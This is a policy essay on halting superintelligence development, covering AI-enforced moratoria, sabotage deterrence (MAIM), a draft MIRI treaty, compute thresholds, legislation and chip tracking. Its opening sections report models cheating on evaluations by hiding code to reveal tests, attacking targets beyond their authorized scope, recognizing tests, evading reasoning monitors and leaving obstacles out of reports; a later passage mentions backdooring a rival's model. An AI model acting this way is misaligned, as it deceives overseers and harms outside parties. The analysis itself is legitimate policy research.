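Current models sometimes ignore the limits people set for them, often to complete a task. METR (2026) caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating more often than any other public model it had evaluated with the same software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal tests it was not supposed to see. A system that ignored its operators' limits in this way while attacking a foreign data center could start a war.

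Newer models do better on some tests and worse on others. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48 percent of the time without its production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. That result was a poor guide to Astra's behavior in a simulation by AISI. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that a prerelease version of Astra attacked the software supply chain of targets outside its assignment in 29.2 percent of runs, against 6.3 percent for Sol. According to Reuters, OpenAI later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

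Such failures are rare in ordinary work. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on 54,218 simulated coding tasks, and monitors flagged 34 cases of more serious misbehavior, about one in 1,600, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. At that rate, a campaign of a million tasks would produce about 600 such cases. An attacker cannot undo damage to another country's power supply the way a software company can usually undo a bad change to its code.

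More testing may not settle the matter, because models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, and good behavior in a simulation is weaker evidence if the model knows it is in one. OpenAI found more signs of this recognition in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The newer model was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning, and more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Building tests also takes time. According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and the Astra models solved it the first time AISI used it. A developer with a seven-month lead could spend most of it building one test that turned out to be too easy.

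### The circularity objection

Many supporters of a pause want time for alignment research, the work of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. A developer that could already build an AI trustworthy enough to stop every rival would have finished much of that research. If it used a less trustworthy AI to stop them, that AI could itself cause the harm the pause was meant to prevent.

One reply, similar to Goertzel's defense of his AI Nanny, is that stopping rivals may need less alignment than making a superintelligence safe in general. Herd expects an AI that follows instructions to be easier to build than one with good values of its own, partly because its operators could correct mistakes. They would use the obedient system to enforce a moratorium, then use the time gained to solve the harder problem. The argument isn't circular if the two problems differ that much in difficulty.

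Even an obedient AI would have a very broad task. It would face defenses that its operators hadn't foreseen, run by people trying to deceive it, and nobody could write instructions for every case in advance. Operators can correct mistakes along the way if they notice them in time and can reverse the consequences, but in a surprise attack they might be unable to do either. In tests, models have also been most likely to exceed their instructions when a task is difficult or impossible, and stopping every rival would probably be harder than any task in those tests.

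Obedience also leaves the choice of orders to whoever controls the system. A commenter on Herd's essay argued that if the AI instead had a conscience, and most people opposed shutting down other AI projects, it would either refuse to fight those people and fail to stop the projects, or fight them and no longer seem good.

A developer could reduce the risk by using AI only for separate tasks, such as finding software flaws or analyzing satellite images, and having people approve every action. This would require much less trust in the AI, and current models can already do some of the work. But the campaign could move only as fast as people could check each action, and rivals a few months behind would soon have similar tools.

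## How rivals respond to sabotage and threats of it

Rivals might react to a developer's plan to stop them long before the developer could carry it out. Critch made this argument in 2022 against people who hoped that a responsible company would perform a pivotal act by forcibly shutting down all other projects.

### Critch's objections and the replies

Critch expects such a plan to harm the company that adopts it. The company would have to hire people willing to treat the rest of the world as an adversary, and other institutions would not want to work with it. As it grew, employees would know one another less well, and a new colleague whose opinions were ordinary outside the company might seem disloyal. Once the company had a powerful system, its employees would feel pressure to use it before a competitor could shut them down or prepare a defense. Rushing to use the system could cause the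 disaster they wanted to prevent.

Competitors would learn of the plan too, if only because people change jobs. They would fear for their property and perhaps their safety, since an attack on hardware can go wrong and hurt people. Critch thinks this fear would make them take more risks as they raced. He wants humanity to have ways of destroying AI hardware in an emergency, for instance if a dangerous system had spread across the internet, but he doesn't want AI developers to prepare them. He would have developers show their most surprising results to influential outsiders, who could help bring in regulation.

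Commenters doubted that outsiders would do much. One pointed out that governments had not banned gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more dangerous, even though people understand plagues better than AI and the research has no comparable economic payoff. Yudkowsky told Critch to get that research banned before proposing anything harder. About a year later, the first commenter conceded that governments had moved slightly closer to stopping AI development.

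Critics also complained that Critch never compared the problems of acting alone with the difficulty of getting every major government to act together. One thought acting alone was several orders of magnitude more likely to succeed, but gave no calculation. Critch answered that nobody can judge the act separately from the preparation for it, which would alarm other labs and institutions. Another commenter thought the plan would hardly affect the race, because companies already had so many reasons to compete. Someone else suggested as a compromise that nobody should found a company to stop other developers, but that a well-intentioned developer that happened to become able to stop them should. That would make hiring easier, but it wouldn't reassure a rival who saw the leading developer getting close to having that ability.

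Critch's argument fits companies better than governments. A company today has little reason to expect a physical attack from a competitor, so a plan for one would be a big change. Governments already spy on one another and prepare cyberattacks. If they feared a rival's superintelligence, the rival's promises of peace would probably not reassure them.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI, try to turn this fear into a source of stability. They call their proposal Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state tried to gain sole control of superintelligence, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and because states would expect this, none would try.

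The name recalls Mutual Assured Destruction, under which a country that suffers a nuclear attack retaliates. Under MAIM, a state would instead sabotage its rival's AI project before the AI was ready. The proposal is partly a prediction that powerful states would sabotage threatening projects anyway, and partly advice on making this less dangerous. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) recommend that states discuss which projects they would not tolerate, begin with mild sabotage, and agree on inspections. They also advise states against protecting their projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a serious escalation.

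*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives a formal reason why ordinary deterrence might fail in a race to advanced AI. In its model of a nuclear standoff, a first strike is worthwhile only if victory is worth more than

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the probability that the strike destroys the enemy's weapons, D is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and I is a cost the attacker pays either way. If I is 1 and D is 100, victory must be worth more than 102 when π is 50 percent, and more than 910 when π is 10 percent. Weapons that can survive a strike therefore discourage one. In the AI race, the model assumes that the winner dominates so completely that the loser cannot retaliate. Waiting doesn't reduce the risk of catastrophe either, because the other side may go ahead. MAIM would impose a penalty before anyone won. But several of its critics doubt that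 the winner would take everything.

### Seeing a project in time

To sabotage a project at the right moment, a state must know how close the project is to superintelligence. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that counting chips and data centers would show this, because a new algorithm could matter just as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025, partly because it needed so little hardware. Arnold also thinks spying to judge a project's progress would look much like spying to steal its methods. A state might attack a harmless cloud service if it overestimated its rival, and would act too late if it underestimated it. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* likewise questions whether states would recognize the threshold of superintelligence before a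 rival crossed it.

Hendrycks and Khoja would treat fully automated AI research as a trigger for sabotage. They say most projections place this months to years before superintelligence. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, a single-author essay from Yudkowsky's institute, objects that automation increases gradually, so a developer could advance in steps too small to justify an attack. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, for example, and it is hard to say what share should have led China to object. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need an exact line. The United States has never specified which cyberattack on its infrastructure would bring a nuclear response, yet rivals seem unwilling to test the limit.

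Inspections would help, but the argument for them is circular, as the MIRI essay points out. The threat of sabotage is supposed to make rivals accept inspections, yet a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. The state could instead attack unrelated targets until the rival opened its data centers, but the rival would have good reason to resist this blackmail. The essay favors limits that outsiders can observe more easily, such as limits on making advanced chips or gathering them in data centers. Such limits would have to stop advanced AI development much earlier, so they would be close to a ban.

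Michael Mazarr of the research organization RAND thinks there may be no right moment to attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps and at different times in different fields. If he is right, MAIM would be hard to apply but also less necessary, since no country would suddenly become dominant.

### Whether sabotage would stop the work

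Frontier AI development is vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it needs billions of dollars' worth of chips, in data centers too large and hot to put underground easily. Most companies have weak security, and powerful states could cut off the best hardware for months or years.

Damaging an AI project is easier than stopping it. According to the MIRI essay, developers watch training closely and can return to a copy saved before the sabotage. Malware that destroyed chips would have to work on different hardware run by different organizations, and operators could turn off the power when they noticed it. The essay gives a firsthand account of war games in which the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. Mazarr argues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other without nuclear weapons.

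In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, writes that a few nuclear explosions high above the United States could damage electronics so widely that AI development would lose years. They would also badly damage the power grid. A much subtler option is to insert hidden malicious behavior into an American model during training, or just claim to have done so. American forces might then be afraid to use the model.

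A state that expected sabotage would prepare for it. Mazarr wants the United States to hide, disperse and duplicate parts of its AI infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the American AI industry more resilient, both to deter conflict and to avoid disruption. Such preparations would make mild sabotage less effective, and a determined rival might then turn to harsher methods. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the preparations would take money and effort away from research, so the threat of sabotage alone would slow the state's AI project.

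### Keeping the conflict limited

The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, which makes even a cyberattack risky. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war, and American leaders who expected this might ignore China's threats. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would reduce the risk of a preventive war over it.

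Leaders who took superintelligence very seriously might attack too soon. Arnold describes how each side could come to fear an attack from the other and decide to strike first. Leaders might also blame the wrong attacker. Even OpenAI took about a week to link the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, and a government that suffered a similar attack could mistake it for foreign sabotage.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM. They think gradual escalation would show how worried a state was while its rival could still back down. Gradual escalation works if mild sabotage persuades the rival to negotiate, but if the sabotage only causes delays, the attacker has to give up or attack more severely. The MIRI essay therefore predicts that MAIM would shift from stopping AI projects to punishing the countries that run them, with a much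 higher risk of war.

Delaney has estimated how likely such threats are to slow AI. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage, and if it did so, a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The figures are personal judgments, and a delay of six months would count as success.

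Rivals might also have less reason for sabotage if the leader could reassure them. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Delaney examines how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use a decisive advantage to dominate them. He raises the possibility of training American models never to help overthrow a foreign government, and blocking anyone from building a model without that rule. But he doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit on itself.

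### What attacks on nuclear programs achieved

On June 7, 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-supplied reactor near Baghdad that had not yet begun operating. Iraq never rebuilt it. Supporters of the raid credit it with keeping Saddam Hussein from having a nuclear weapon when he invaded Kuwait in 1990. Dick Cheney, the American defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, later thanked the Israeli air force commander for making that war easier. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found that the raid led Saddam to start a secret weapons program, although it also forced Iraq to use a slower and more difficult method. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a weapon, and it took the war and years of inspections to end the program. Historians don't agree on how long the raid delayed Iraq, and on Braut-Hegghammer's account it is unclear whether it did.

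Stuxnet, a computer worm that most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, damaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant by changing their speed. Iran replaced about 1,000 of them in late 2009 and early 2010. According to the MIRI essay, the worm probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have reached. Obama administration officials estimated that it delayed Iran's nuclear program by 18 months to two years. Some outside analysts thought the effect was much smaller, because Iran kept producing enriched uranium and soon had more centrifuges than before. The program continued to grow until Iran accepted negotiated limits, first in 2013 and more fully in 2015.

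In June 2025, Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, including the enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. President Trump said the bombs had obliterated them. An early American intelligence assessment estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear program by only a few months, while the Pentagon later estimated one to two years. Rafael Grossi, who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could resume some enrichment within months. These estimates partly measure different things, since a country can restart a few centrifuges long before it can build a weapon. Before the strikes, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the agency, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still could not verify where this uranium was.

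After the bombings, Iraq and Iran both made their programs harder to observe. This is a serious problem for MAIM, because a state may get only one chance to attack a project while it can still see it. Neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the cases are also weak evidence of how China or the United States would respond.

### How quickly an AI project could recover

Chips would probably take longest to replace. Iran makes its own centrifuges, whereas the most advanced AI chips come from a few factories. An American developer could buy or rent replacements, outbidding other customers if necessary. A Chinese developer would have more trouble, because China has far less AI hardware and American export controls limit what it can buy. But an attack would have to destroy a large share of a developer's chips to cause a long delay. If a developer lost 11 percent of its chips at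 the start of a five-month training run, and the rest continued at the same speed, the run would take only about 19 days longer.

Trained models are much easier to protect from sabotage than uranium is. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes, and a 10-gigabit connection can copy it in under half an hour. A developer could keep copies in several countries, and an attacker would have to find all of them. Stealing one copy would be easier than destroying every copy, and could narrow the leader's advantage enough to make sabotage unnecessary. But theft would make things worse for anyone who wanted AI development to stop, because another state would then have the model.

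Knowledge would survive sabotage too. Israel killed Iranian nuclear scientists before and during the 2025 attacks, but many others remained. Delaney lists assassinating leading AI researchers among the actions China might take, but most people who can do frontier research would remain. A saved model that could do AI research would also preserve some of the expertise.

Sabotage could delay a project by weeks or months, or longer if the attacker also cut off new chips. That might be enough for a state that wanted time to negotiate, but the target might build its next project in a hidden facility. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists how long a state would need to build secret data centers as an open question, and one that matters a lot if countries rely on sabotage.

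### Power without a check

If sabotage did work completely, one party could stop everyone else's AI development without being stopped itself. It could shut down a rival's AI for being dangerous, or for threatening its own profits or political position, and outsiders could not make it explain or reverse the decision. Earlier promises would do little to restrain it because, as Delaney points out, a state with a decisive advantage no longer has to respond to normal international pressure. Such a state might still avoid a war of conquest, since it could lose trade or expose its cities to surviving nuclear weapons. Those risks would do little to deter it from quietly preventing others from building AI.

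But states could share control of the system instead of leaving it to a single company or government. They could authorize it in advance, define what it may attack, and require several governments to approve each action. Some countries already control their armies and police reasonably well through courts and elections, even though no citizen could resist those forces. Critch's position allows for shared state control, since he accepts the ability to destroy hardware but objects to AI developers preparing it. Hendrycks and colleagues also discuss off-switches that states would hold jointly.

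Joint authorization would keep one company from deciding for the whole world, but governments would still have to control the system and know that it obeyed them and not its developer. They would also have to agree on voting rules. A veto for every large state would let each protect its own AI project, but without any vetoes, a majority could order an attack on a nuclear-armed minority. The Baruch Plan would have removed the veto over punishing violations of its rules on atomic energy, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan partly for that reason.

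Governments could restrain an AI system that blocks AI development only if they stayed strong enough to shut it down. A state that strong could also defend a forbidden AI project against the system. The more control states had over the system, the more its power to stop AI development would depend on their continued agreement, just as a treaty would.

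## What a government ban would prohibit

A government ban on superintelligence alone would be hard to enforce, because tests could identify a superintelligent system only after someone had built it. Most proposals therefore also limit things that inspectors can measure earlier, such as the size of a training run or the number of chips in one place.

### The MIRI draft

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The United States and China would lead a coalition and form its Executive Council. The council's decisions would have to be unanimous, so either country could block them. Under the council, a technical body would track chips, inspect sites and update the treaty's limits as AI changed. MIRI's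 *Summary* covers fifteen articles, many of them modeled on arms control agreements, such as the short-notice inspections in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Under the draft, anyone could train a model with fewer than 10²² operations without approval. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to report its code, data and expected number of operations, and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. The technical body could examine the unfinished model and pause the run. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. A separate limit of 10²³ applies to post-training, the further training that turns a general model into a useful assistant or makes it better at hard problems. Without that limit, developers could keep improving existing models.

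These limits are far below current practice. Training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations, and by 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵.

The draft also covers chips, to make secret training harder. Anyone with a cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to move it to a monitored site. Inspectors would check that the chips were not being used for forbidden training or research, and if they couldn't tell, the site would have to close. Chip factories would also have to accept monitoring or shut down.

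The chip limit and the training limits fit together fairly well. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. But they would pass 10²² in 18 days, so the reporting of medium-sized runs would depend partly on the honesty of people with small clusters.

Finding the chips that already exist would be a large task. Scher and colleagues answer the objection that newly made chips will soon outnumber existing ones by arguing that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. A country with 10,000 hidden chips can do the same work with them whether the rest of the world has a million or a hundred million.

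The draft also restricts research on better training methods, more efficient AI chips and ways to spread training across many sites. Scher and colleagues call such restrictions "normally a bad idea" but see no alternative. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability to a third each year. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of 7.2. Developers could use only approved methods in the medium-sized training runs that remained legal, so an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Medical diagnosis, self-driving cars and other narrow applications would stay legal.

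### Countries that stay out

A halt by the United States and China alone might last only a couple of years before another country caught up. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all other states to join, either under pressure from these two countries or in return for security and access to AI for permitted uses. States that refused would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them.

If a state or company tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could impose sanctions, deny visas or go to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could attack the project's facilities by cyber or military means. According to MIRI, members that attacked would have to give their reasons publicly, limit other damage and stop once the forbidden work had stopped, and the Executive Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. Hendrycks and colleagues describe similar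 sabotage, but without agreed rules. Such rules could prevent misunderstandings among members, but a nuclear-armed outsider would not have agreed to them and might treat the attack as an act of war.

The treaty has no end date. Members might lift the restrictions once alignment research had a years-long record of success and a cautious, globally monitored AI project existed. A member could leave after giving 12 months' notice.

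Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. They also warned that AI able to automate research would require controls on inference, and therefore more intrusive inspection. Models have since become much better at research tasks, so a treaty signed in 2027 would probably need stricter rules than the draft.

### Where to set the training limit

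Other proposals set higher thresholds. According to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the threshold in the Sanders–Casar bill is 10²⁵ operations. S. 2938, a 2025 Senate bill, applies to systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Congress Docket. It would create a federal evaluation program rather than a ban, although the text on Congress.wiki also includes a request for options to prevent superintelligence, including nationalization. The physicist Anthony Aguirre has proposed an outright limit of 10²⁷ operations.

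The table shows how many H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak for five months, would reach each line.

| Proposal | Operations | Effect above the line | H100s needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitored runs | 10²² | Approval and monitoring | 2 |
| Scher and colleagues, prohibited runs | 10²⁴ | Ban | 190 |
| Sanders–Casar bill | 10²⁵ | Pause until safety rules exist | 1,900 |
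| S. 2938 | 10²⁶ | Federal evaluation | 19,000 |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | Ban | 190,000 |

A lower limit leaves more room for error. Nobody knows how much training a dangerous model would take, and the amount is falling. If it falls by two-thirds each year, a capability that takes 10²⁷ operations today will take 10²⁴ in a little over six years. A limit of 10²⁷ would have allowed GPT-6 Astra, if the rough estimate of 5 × 10²⁶ operations for its training is right.

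But a lower limit would affect many more people. At 2025 prices, 190 H100s cost about $6 million, which a university or small company might be able to afford, while 190,000 cost about $6 billion. Inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters, and society would lose more models that were useful and posed little danger. With a high limit, governments could concentrate on a few very large companies, and those companies' rivals would have less reason to oppose the law.

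In October 2026, the investor David Sacks complained about a draft bill that would treat models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier systems. He said Anthropic had written the bill and warned that it would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley (24/7 Wall St., *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). He is right that a fixed threshold covers more companies as computing gets cheaper. But algorithms also improve, so each year the same 10²⁵ operations can train a more capable model. If lawmakers raised the threshold to spare small companies, they would allow some of the models that a ban is supposed to prevent.

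A ban could also set its limit in dollars. The AI Kill Switch Act, a milder American bill, covers models that cost at least $100 million to train, according to James (2026), in *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*. If H100 chips rent for $3 an hour each and the whole sum is spent renting them, that buys about 5 × 10²⁵ operations. As chips improve, the same money will buy more operations, so a fixed dollar limit will allow larger training runs.

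### Making chips that cannot train

Under the MIRI draft, a country that broke the treaty would still have its chips and could return to training quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if governments dismantled the chips and the industry that makes them, rebuilding might take a decade or more. But people would then be much less able to use existing AI.

In October 2026, researchers at Berkeley and elsewhere proposed a ten-year pause as a compromise. During the pause, factories would make only chips that can run models but not train them. Supporters of the proposal at Berkeley include Holliday and Fithian.

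Chips that can run AI models but not train them are conceivable because training demands more of the hardware. During training, chips have to calculate how each parameter should change and store the new values, and in a large run thousands of chips have to exchange these changes quickly. A manufacturer could permanently fix one model's parameters in a chip, which would prevent training but make the chip useless for other models. The MIRI draft would also allow limits on the speed of connections between chips. These limits would be less restrictive, but programmers might find ways to train despite them.

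This approach is attractive because inspectors could concentrate on factories. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and TSMC makes most of them on machines that only ASML builds. A country that wanted to resume large-scale training would have to change what its factories made and then wait for enough chips, which would give other countries time to respond.

Restricting new chips to running models would not affect the training chips already in use. Governments would have to collect those, monitor them or wait for them to fall out of use. Some training also consists largely of running a model. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the training process adjusts its parameters according to the scores. The new chips could generate the attempts while a smaller number of old chips made the adjustments. The new chips could also run AI systems that searched for better algorithms, so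 a pause enforced only through hardware would probably need limits on research too.

### The American and British bills

Sanders and Casar's bill would set the same penalties for violating its permanent ban on superintelligence and its temporary pause on other advanced AI, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Individuals who broke or evaded either could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains as forced dissolution and a permanent end to the business.

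After the pause, developers would have to submit plans before starting work and get federal approval before releasing a system publicly. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that the bill would also ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design weapons of mass destruction. Casar told reporters the bill targets AI that builds better versions of itself without human input, according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

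The pause would end once a new federal department had set safety rules, so its length would depend on the administration. A president who opposed the pause could set up the department quickly and approve weak rules, while one who wanted a longer pause could delay the rules. Only the ban on superintelligence would remain until Congress repealed it.

The bill had little chance in the Republican Congress of 2026, as the Los Angeles Times noted in September (*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026). Both versions, S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, will expire in committee when the new Congress meets in January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will by then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

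Those majorities are too small to pass the bill without Republican votes, because opponents can block most bills in the Senate unless 60 members vote to end debate. President Trump, who told the United Nations that "We will only encourage superintelligence", could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber. Even if every Democrat voted to override, about 30 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join them. Landes also doubts that every Democrat would accept 20-year prison terms.

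In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. Voters also passed restrictions in about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centers, but those campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would have stopped the construction of new data centers until Congress passed AI safeguards. It would have limited the growth of compute but left companies free to train in the data centers they already had.

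The British bill to ban superintelligence would directly affect Google DeepMind, one of the leading developers, which has its headquarters in London, although DeepMind's American parent company could move the work abroad. The bill has little prospect of passing while the government opposes the ban. Its more than 70 supporters are a small minority of the House of Commons's 650 members, and the government controls most of the time for debating laws.

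### Rules short of a ban

Several milder American bills would let development continue until the government found a specific danger. Under the FRONTIER Act, the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The Sanders–Casar bill, by contrast, would stop developers from proceeding until the new rules existed. Lori Trahan, one of the FRONTIER Act's two main sponsors, is now rewriting it. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her new version would make developers disclose when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

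The Kill Switch Act would require developers to maintain ways to shut down their most advanced systems. The Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or stop a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day. But the bill exempts incidents during red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. This exemption could be a large gap, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a cybersecurity evaluation.

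Amodei's legislative outline of November 30, 2026, would slow the use of AI to build better AI by requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help build its successor. During the wait, a developer could continue research with its staff and older models, so the effect would depend on how much the new model sped up research. If it doubled the pace, the wait would reduce the developer's progress over six months by 17 to 25 percent. If it made research ten times as fast, the reduction would be 30 to 45 percent.

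The wait would give outsiders time to test the model before it influenced the next one. Regulators would have to know how companies used models internally to enforce it, which is harder than noticing a public release. They would also need a way to decide when a model was "much more capable" than the last. Amodei's plan does not limit the total amount of training.

Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, proposed an international standards body in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2026. Countries that could not agree on a ban might still accept common safety tests, particularly if their companies had to pass them to sell abroad. In 2023, Trager and colleagues suggested that an international organization certify countries whose AI regulation met its standards, and that governments restrict trade in AI products and chips with uncertified countries. This would put pressure on countries outside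 the system without threatening their data centers. But standards halt a project only if they include a requirement the project can't meet, and countries close to the frontier of AI development would have reasons to keep such requirements out.

### Whether the law can define superintelligence

Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. At first, it included any system that could match human performance in a broad range of domains, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The version they introduced on September 23, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, requires a system to exceed human performance in most domains. The change could matter for existing models, which arguably match people in many kinds of intellectual work, because the bill's new department would supervise the destruction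 of any superintelligence it found.

The new wording still doesn't specify which humans to compare the system with or how to count domains. A second part of the definition covers any system capable of destroying or disempowering humanity, which nobody can test directly. The listed precursor characteristics have the opposite problem of being too easy to find, since some models already deceive people in tests. GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, hid code from METR's evaluators. If deception in one test were enough for a model to qualify, the ban could apply to models that millions of people use.

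*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, includes systems able to subvert shutdown commands in the ban. But under the bill's summary, the new department would supervise the removal of that ability. This difference adds to the uncertainty, because a developer would need to know whether it could fix the model or might have committed a crime.

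A ban that defined AI broadly could cover ordinary software. *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, includes systems that learn from experience and improve when exposed to data, which describes many spam filters. The word "superintelligence" is also less clear now that Trump has ordered his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" in government documents. An official reference to it may now mean any AI.

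One reply is that the definition of superintelligence can remain vague if the offenses are precise. The MIRI draft mentions superintelligence in its statement of purpose, but its limits on training and chips are numerical. An engineer can calculate beforehand whether a training run will exceed 10²⁴ operations, and an inspector can check. But such limits are only indirectly related to danger, so a harmless model may exceed them while a dangerous one that uses a new method stays below them.

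### Whether governments have the authority

US courts can strike down a criminal law if it is unclear what the law forbids, so a vague definition could make the ban unenforceable. Courts would probably look closely at a law with 20-year sentences. Numerical limits would be easier to defend. The corporate death penalty might face a separate challenge, because American companies generally get their charters from states rather than the federal government.

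Restrictions on research would also conflict with freedom of speech. MIRI cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which certain nuclear information is secret from the moment someone produces it. In 1979, the government used such rules to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the rules were constitutional. AI research would be harder to classify as secret because so much of it is already public and has ordinary commercial uses.

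A treaty would need 67 votes in the Senate, although presidents sometimes make international agreements that Congress approves by ordinary majorities. Under the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body could, in an emergency, change important thresholds for up to 30 days without the Executive Council's approval. An international official's decision could then make a training run illegal in the United States. Congress could require an American agency to adopt each change first, but this would slow the response to a new danger.

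Opponents also worry that governments would misuse the power to track chips and researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan could help authoritarian rulers, but they think the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. They suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries as safeguards. Their comparison is persuasive only if superintelligence is likely to arrive fairly soon without a ban, so it won't persuade people who think superintelligence is far off or impossible.

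## Finding chips that have been hidden

Enforcing a limit on training requires inspectors to know where the chips are. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) divide enforcement into three problems: keeping monitored chips from doing forbidden work, making sure all new chips go to monitored sites, and finding the chips that already exist elsewhere. The two work for the Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit concerned with threats to humanity's survival. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, although the eight proposals they compared focus more on chips that inspectors already know about.

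### Monitored chips and new chips

Inspectors can check the chips in a known building by visiting, installing tamper-proof cameras, measuring power use and network traffic, and repeating part of a declared job to see whether the result matches. If they still can't tell what the chips are doing, the operator can cut the power to the whole building while inspectors confirm that it stays off. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) calls this a last resort because nobody could then use those chips to run existing models either. A lower training limit would mean more sites to inspect and higher costs, but inspectors would still know where the sites are.

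New chips are fairly easy to track because their production depends on only a few companies. TSMC makes most AI chips and dominates the packaging that joins processors to memory, and only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, estimates that even a technologically advanced country would need more than a decade to copy this supply chain.

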